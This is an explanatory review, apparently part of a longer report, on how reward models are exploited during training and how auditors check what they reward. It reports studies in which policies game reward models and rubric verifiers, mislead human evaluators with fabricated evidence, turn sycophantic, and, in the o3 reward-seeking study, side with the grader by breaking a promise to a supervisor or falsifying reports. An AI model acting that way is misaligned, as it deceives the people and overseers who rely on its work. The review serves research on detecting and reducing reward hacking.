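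Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. They used each model to train the same policy, and the measured reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, mathematics and coding, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

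On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. This fits the view that unsound reasons lead to bad policies, but comparing one pair of reward models can't establish it, because the two also differ in size and training.

A benchmark may predict policy quality better if it is closer to the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, both when the reward model is used to pick the best answer and when it is used for reinforcement learning.

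### Why some ranking errors do no harm

Accuracy is only weakly linked to policy quality, partly because it counts every ranking error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some errors barely affect training and others speed it up.

Their argument starts from how reinforcement learning changes a policy. Each possible answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. In the simplest case, where answers have no features in common, the logit grows at the rate

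probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward of the policy's answers)

An answer that scores below the average therefore becomes less probable, and it usually makes little difference whether the reward model scores it slightly or far below. Errors about very improbable answers also matter little, because the first factor is close to zero.

Helpful errors are more surprising. Suppose a policy can answer the Berlin Wall question with an accurate history (true reward 1), the bare date (0.8) or something wrong (−1). At the start it gives the history 1% of the time, the bare date 20% and wrong answers 79%, so the average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The history's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the bare date's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the bare date almost every time. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and the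 history is only 0.2 better and has a tiny probability, so progress almost stops.

Suppose the reward model also wrongly gives the bare date −1. The average falls to −0.98. The history's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 while the logit of the bare date shrinks slightly, so the policy moves straight toward the history. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is improbable enough at the start.

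The proof covers a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model. It also assumes that answers share no features. If a mediocre answer resembles the best one, as the bare date resembles a history that includes it, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy learn the best one, which would make the error less useful or not useful at all.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about the partial credit that rubrics give. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to begin its response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both methods tended to work.

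To apply the theory to reward models, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, average score of the policy's answers)

Suppose a reward model scores the policy's own answers to a prompt 0.5 on average, the preferred answer 0.1, and the rejected answer 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both answers score below the average and training will move away from both. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, both measures would count an error. Because the average depends on the policy, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

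The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model, which was not used for training, as a substitute for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers, as the theory would suggest, did not consistently help.

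These correlations are far lower than those Lai and colleagues found for their score that also requires sound reasons. Theirs were above 0.9, but they tested only a handful of reward models. Nobody has yet shown that such a score would correlate as strongly across Shang and colleagues' 13 models and four policies.

Shang and colleagues suggest two explanations for what their measure still misses. Rankings show which answer is better but not by how much, and benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter for a particular policy. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality much worse than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. Asking for sound reasons would not supply the missing prompts and answers, or the missing recordings of a spoon behind the head. If a policy keeps changing, developers may not know which cases are missing until the policy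 produces them.

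## Which reward models can be exploited

A policy can raise its reward without improving its answers wherever the score differs from the quality of an answer. It can differ because the reward model mispredicts the raters, or because the raters misjudge the answer:

score − quality = (predicted rating − actual rating) + (actual rating − quality)

The first difference on the right is the prediction gap, and the second is the rater gap. Suppose no rater notices the wrong date in the long Berlin Wall answer, so the raters prefer it by 1.0 although it is worse by 2.0. A reward model that predicts these raters perfectly has a prediction gap of zero, but the rater gap is still 3.0. A model that put the long answer ahead by 1.5 would add a prediction gap of 0.5.

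A perfect predictor of human ratings closes only the prediction gap, and the rater gap is harder to notice. A policy that exploits the prediction gap writes answers that score well but that people dislike, so the problem shows up in new ratings. New ratings don't expose a policy that exploits the rater gap, because raters give its answers higher ratings.

### Optimizing against an imperfect predictor

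*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* isolates the prediction gap by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model both supplies the ratings and defines quality, so there is no rater gap. The researchers used it because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

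As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting policy (the KL divergence), the results fit these curves:

best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy's score counts as zero. The number α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Picking the best of n answers produces a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

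Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n score then peaks at 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. This value of d corresponds to a drift of 6.25, which results from picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At a drift of 16 the score has fallen to 0.8, and at 25 the policy is no better than when it started. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000.

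Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then

expected gain in gold score = gain in proxy score × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score would also be a gain in the gold score, so the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The gold score fell, so the noise must have had a different distribution, or the proxy's errors must have grown as the policy moved away from answers like those the proxy was trained on. The proxy's errors grew this way when Tien and colleagues' policy learned to spin the robot arm.

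Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and so did more data, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would resist optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. They found weak evidence for this, which favors the predictive approach, but Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show that a low error on held-out data can be misleading.

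Penalizing drift did not raise the gold score at any given amount of drift. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Gold scores peaked at almost the same drift for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

That study used GPT-3 models, which are now old, but later researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied language models that act as judges during training, and found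 that size is a poor guide to how exploitable a judge is, because judges of the same size from different model families differed widely.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows mathematically that even a tiny prediction error can matter when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose an honest "I don't know" is worth 0.50 and a confident guess 0.49, but the reward model overrates the guess by 0.02. A policy that only maximizes the score switches entirely from honesty to guessing. Xu proves that a bonus for keeping behavior random makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. A drift penalty has a similar effect here. With β at 1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the error raises the probability of guessing only from 49.75% to 50.25%.

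Random mistakes by raters are less of a threat. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of their labels, the achievable reward still grew with more data in roughly the same way.

### When people approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the rater gap with real people. They trained one policy to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare people's approval with correctness.

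On the reading task, the reward came from either a task-specific reward model trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments or a general one trained on Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests each.

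The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgments in error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
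| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A different mix of questions can't explain the rise in accepted wrong answers, because those figures cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators put in at least as much effort on the trained policy's answers, and spent slightly longer on its programs.

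Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry", because nobody set out to train a misleading policy. After training, the policy produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

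Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The code also cut the policy's copy of the story so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. A policy in that position can't learn to be right, but it can learn to be persuasive. (The first author of the original study replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.)

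The critics then repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer language model, supplying the full story and having the policy reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, yet the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, but they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also too long for the policy's input.

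People accepted more wrong answers after the original training, so a policy can exploit the rater gap at least when it has little chance of finding the right answer. When the policy can find the right answer, the effect may differ greatly in size from the one in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments. Chandna and colleagues agree that exploitation is a general risk, and note that it has already happened in deployed systems that optimized for users' feedback.

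*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. This substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. Some of the fabrication came from hallucination rather than deception. Models were both better behaved and more persuasive when the experiment combined guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that took into account how the persuasion worked.

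Information about the evaluator can also help, as supporters of modeling the chooser would expect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the policy a label for the evaluator's quality, so that it can learn how answers for lenient and strict evaluators differ. At test time, the developer supplies the label for a strict evaluator. In a test of sycophancy, this lowered how often the policy wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffled labels brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the information in the labels. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the policy stayed sycophantic.

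### Rubrics as targets

Replacing ratings with a rubric of written criteria leaves two similar gaps. The verifier, which is the model that checks answers against the rubric, may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet. An answer may also meet every criterion and still be bad because the rubric omits something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models checked the policy's answers against the same criteria. The researchers then looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated how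 many of these new credits all three models rejected.

With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in medicine about as much as the smaller policy did.

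In 36% of the mistakes, the verifier gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

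Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the medical policy trained with the strong verifier had become better overall. Three judge models using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both policies' answers on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
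|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for containing something, and fell slightly for being correct or leaving something out.

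A rubric for a question about the Berlin Wall might have nine facts to mention and one criterion for avoiding errors, all weighted equally. An accurate answer that mentions five of the facts scores 0.6. A rambling answer that mentions all nine but gets several dates wrong scores 0.9. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, though the facts it should include are easy to list.

These results are limited because the judges were all language models, which may share blind spots, and each configuration had only one training run. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is a correlation, which the researchers suggest testing by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

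### Planting the bias or computing the true reward

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed, CHERRL, that adds a single known bias:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a phrase that blesses the reader, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, and tested each feature on both. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

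The timing depended on whether the feature correlated with good work early in training. On the instruction-following data, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely to succeed at the task, and the policy began to exploit those words at step 116. Answers containing self-praise were less likely to succeed, and the policy didn't begin to exploit self-praise until step 478. The pattern was the same on the health data, though six runs is a small sample. A bias that correlates with quality thus seems easiest for a policy to discover. It is also the hardest for a reward model to separate from quality, as in the example of length and accuracy.

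Exploiting the bias made the policy worse at its task. The original model scored 31.7% on an instruction-following benchmark. Training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3%, and training with it lowered the score to between 23.7% and 27.3%.

CHERRL still uses a language model's score as its measure of quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features settled each decision. A language model explains the decisions by citing features, and apart from small penalties its true score is

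2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of necessary features that the model cites. If three features determine a decision and the model cites only those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

The researchers trained the same model on the exact score and on flawed versions of it. One flawed version measured only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Another measured recall but not precision, and a third measured only whether the model stated the right decision. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731.

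| Reward used in training | Reported score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficient features | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall rewards by citing more features, since neither reward penalizes irrelevant ones. With the decision-only reward, it almost always stated the right decision, so it had nothing left to exploit and learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

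This matters for reward models that learn from stated reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also uses a form of recall to measure rationale consistency, but it requires every model to list the same number of reasons, which makes this kind of padding harder.

Not every flawed reward did harm. A language model judge did none in this task because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed reward preferred the worse of two prepared explanations and whether it tended to score them too high. These two measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure that would follow, but did not reliably predict its size. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven, but the amount varied.

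### Policies that aim to please the grader

In the cases so far, a policy might have found what scores well by chance. A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a policy that aims to help its users behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior.

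Their method changes what the policy believes about the grader:

1. They write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. For example, the grader might favor single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership favors double ones.
2. They write a matching set of documents with the two preferences swapped.
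3. They train one copy of the policy on each set and give both copies the same tasks.
4. If both copies tend to follow whatever their documents say about the grader, the policy sides with the grader.

The documents need to give the two parties conflicting wishes. In early trials with only one party's wishes, policies often acted as if everyone else wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as training progressed. Results for conflicts between two parties other than the grader changed little.

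The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late stage of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When those beliefs were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early stage broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave similar results.

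The increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, such as later models absorbing the documents better or having longer to recall them as they reason, and found none that accounted for the results.

The graders in this training run were probably mostly automated code checks, so the results don't directly concern reward models that predict human ratings. The results are still relevant to those models, because they give the highest score to whatever they predict raters will like. Suppose raters judge 950 of 1,000 prompts correctly. A policy that aims at quality and one that aims at raters' approval earn the same reward on those 950, but the approval-seeking policy earns more on the other 50. Training therefore favors the approval-seeking policy, whether the rewards come from the raters or from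 a model that predicts their ratings perfectly.

More training data may not correct this. Adding examples usually helps when a policy has learned the wrong goal, because pursuing that goal will earn a low reward on some of them. But a policy that correctly anticipates its grader earns a high reward on the new examples too. Højmark and colleagues also found that training a model to cheat on tests made it far more sensitive to the grader's preferences about coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

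An explanatory reward model also grades outputs, so a policy can learn to exploit it in the same way. It helps only if it gives the right answer on some of those 50 prompts.

### Are explanatory reward models safer?

The best argument that reward models that explain ratings are safer is that developers can remove a bias once they know about it. CHERRL shows how much this can help, because its runs without the bonus are equivalent to finding the planted bias and removing only that. A reward model that only predicts ratings has no separate part to delete, although its developer can still change the data.

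Each kind of explanation helps with different errors. Identifying causal features can narrow the prediction gap on new kinds of answers, but not the rater gap. A model of the chooser can narrow the rater gap if developers have measured how raters go wrong. A rubric can also narrow that gap if it includes what raters miss and the verifier can check it.

A policy can still exploit a reward model that writes out its reasons if some of those reasons are unsound. Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B, the reward model whose policy collapsed, gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on another benchmark.

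Scoring answers against a list of criteria also misses anything not on the list. Raters who compare whole answers can penalize rambling even if nobody told them to, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges noticed the loss of concision once they stopped using the rubric. An overall rating can therefore be harder to exploit than a detailed list, as long as people notice the fault.

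Developers can look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The RubricArmor system has one language model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

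Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time. The best rival method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt reached 70.1%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Most of the improvement came from the deliberate attacks, since a version that wrote ordinary answers instead of attacks reached only 72.8%.

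None of these experiments compared a rubric with a reward model trained on human ratings for the same task, so they can't show which is harder to exploit under equal pressure. RubricArmor also depends on a model that recognizes the defects.

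## Can people check what a reward model rewards

Anyone can read a rubric before using it to train a policy. A standard reward model is harder to check, because it has billions of weights and outputs a single number. To find out what a reward model rewards, an auditor can examine the preference data, the trained model, or any explanation the model writes of its verdicts.

Preference data can show which features correlate with winning answers, and so what a reward model might learn, but not what a particular model learned. Experiments on the trained model can show what changes its score, but not whether raters wanted it to respond that way. Until someone tests it against the score, a written explanation from the model shows only that the model can produce a plausible reason.

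An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the score. Suppose a reward model scores the long Berlin Wall answer higher, and its explanation is that the history is useful. If replacing the history with equally long filler doesn't lower the score, the explanation is unfaithful, even if every rater gave the same reason. Rationale consistency wouldn't detect this, because it measures agreement with raters' reasons.

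### Turning choices into principles

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start from people's choices and look for a short constitution that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one won, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
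2. A program groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons and records which answer the principle favors, or that it is irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top few.

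The researchers first tried this on choices they had invented using known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 87% of the choices with the constitution and 38% without it. When the researchers picked the constitution's principles at random instead of testing them, the model reproduced only 52%. A language model's guesses about why someone chose an answer are therefore not very reliable until someone checks them against other choices.

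The results on real human choices are harder to interpret. On AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, GPT-4o predicted 68% of unseen choices with a constitution and 73% without one. Because it already matched most of the raters' choices without a constitution, the 68% agreement is not evidence that the constitution explains those choices. When the researchers reversed every choice in the data and wrote new constitutions, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one, so the principles did carry information about the choices.

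Findeis and colleagues looked for unwanted preferences by generating 400 principles, picking out the suspicious ones and testing them on about 13,000 comparisons. The table shows how often people chose the answer a principle favored and, in parentheses, the share of comparisons it applied to. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

| Answer favored by the principle | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
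|---|---|---|---|
| Overly long | 52 (80) | 57 (97) | 58 (97) |
| Has a numbered list | 73 (12) | 62 (46) | 72 (18) |
| Takes a firm position and ignores nuance | 59 (11) | 57 (11) | 49 (31) |
| Too general or vague | 30 (16) | 27 (10) | 26 (23) |

The wording of a principle can make a preference look worse than it is. The language model applied "overly long" to 97% of Arena comparisons, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them contained an answer that was too long. The model probably just marked the longer answer in each pair, in which case the 57% shows a mild preference for longer answers rather than for padding.

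Very different constitutions may also reproduce the same choices equally well, which Findeis and colleagues compare to Breiman's Rashomon effect. They don't claim that raters used the principles. They also warn that the method will miss some biases, so a constitution that looks harmless doesn't prove that the data are harmless.

### Finding features without guessing them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let a statistical method find the differences between answers before a language model describes them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features from which it can roughly rebuild the list. The method has four steps:

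1. An existing language tool converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. The autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, such as the use of emojis. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't fit. About 20 of the 32 features usually survive.
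4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The first three steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, and they don't use the votes. If the two answers to every question are equally formal, no number of votes can reveal whether people like formality.

The next table compares predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same votes. The measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The last column divides the features' improvement over guessing by the reward model's.

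| Dataset | Reward model | Readable features | Share of improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30 |

The average share is 67%. On Arena, a handful of readable features predict votes nearly as well as an opaque model with 3 billion parameters, but on Anthropic's data most of what the reward model learned remains unexplained. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning probably don't encode whether it is correct. The method is therefore a poor way to discover that raters overlook wrong dates.

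Some of the Community Alignment raters wrote explanations of their choices, which the autoencoder never saw. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

The most worrying preference was on Arena, where refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and overall accuracy on the other questions did not fall. Guessing would give 25% on the safety questions. This is strong evidence that inspecting the data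 can be useful, because the researchers found the problem, located the responsible votes and measured the effect of changing them.

A correlation can also mislead an auditor. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political center or left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, which were often requests for practical advice. A reward model trained on these votes might still give a low score to an answer about sustainability when somebody asks for one.

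Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features with the ten best principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Across the datasets, 43 of the 50 features had a statistically significant link to people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly, and did not include Arena voters' dislike of refusals. But some principles remained significant in a regression that included both lists, so an auditor could learn something from each method.

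### Editing an answer and scoring it again

A reward model may not learn every pattern in its training data, and it may retain tendencies from the language model it was built on. An auditor can test what a trained model responds to by changing one thing in an answer and checking whether the score changes. Such edits can also serve as training data, as in Crome.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o makes the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better, changing as little else as possible. The attribute probably influenced the reward model's preference if the change flips it, and probably had less influence if the preference stays the same.

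In one check, the method detected a known difference in training. Only one of the three reward models tested had been trained on a dataset about harmlessness, and on that dataset its preferences were the most sensitive to edits that made a good answer more harmful.

The edits also showed that a reward model can prefer the right answer and still reward bad qualities. For a question about betting on dog fights, this reward model correctly preferred an answer that declined to help. But its score for that answer rose when an edit added disrespectful language or false information. The rejected answer's score also rose when an edit added details on how to spot a winning dog. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also tended to give disrespectful edits higher scores.

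A fixed list can reveal only the attributes on it, and explaining each new pair takes another round of edits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, therefore train a language model to propose explanations and use the reward model's reactions to improve it:

1. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers that the reward model has scored and lists "mechanisms", specific behaviors that might explain the higher score. A smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate these lists from 4,825 examples.
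2. The explainer proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 new pairs.
3. Another language model adds each behavior to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, leaving the rest alone as far as it can.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers. A mechanism passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
5. The explainer trains on the results, so that it becomes more likely to propose mechanisms that pass and less likely to propose ones that fail.

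In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed mechanism is that the reward model favors answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct statement later in the other answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The second edit is the better test because the first also made the answer clearer and more accurate. The original version of that answer had included a muddled remark about cattle having wings.

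The table shows the percentage of mechanisms that passed in both directions, for three reward models with 300 new pairs each. The last two columns use an explainer with 4 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer before step 5 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

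Learning from the reward model's reactions clearly helped the explainer, but more than half of its mechanisms still failed at least one of the two tests. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small.

He and colleagues also gave a language model a mechanism and the two answers, and asked which answer should score higher by that mechanism alone. In 92% of cases for FsfairX, the language model picked the answer that the reward model preferred. So most of the mechanisms described a real difference between the answers and correctly predicted the preferred one, but only 48% passed when the researchers edited that difference. An auditor who tested explanations only by how well they predict the preferred answer would trust many that fail when someone edits the answer.

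A faithful explanation can show that a reward model rewards the wrong thing. When a user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, RM-Mistral gave a score of 4.8 to an answer that worked through the steps and concluded that v is 24, and 2.4 to one that just stated v is 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. Removing the step-by-step presentation from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3, so the model was evidently rewarding the presentation.

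### From suspected faults to a better model

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for faults in RM-Mistral. They took 50 pairs and kept a mechanism only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and the mechanism passed both edits. GPT-5.5 grouped what was left into six suspected forms of reward hacking:

- padding the answer
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
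- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- wording advice more firmly than the evidence warrants
- attaching precise estimates of uncertainty

To correct faults of this kind, the researchers added the wrongly rewarded feature to answers that people had already rejected. They left the preferred answers unchanged, so the reward model had to learn that the feature doesn't make up for a worse answer. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary comparisons and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same total amount of ordinary data. The figures are accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to reward hacking.

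| Reward model | Original (%) | More ordinary data (%) | Targeted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

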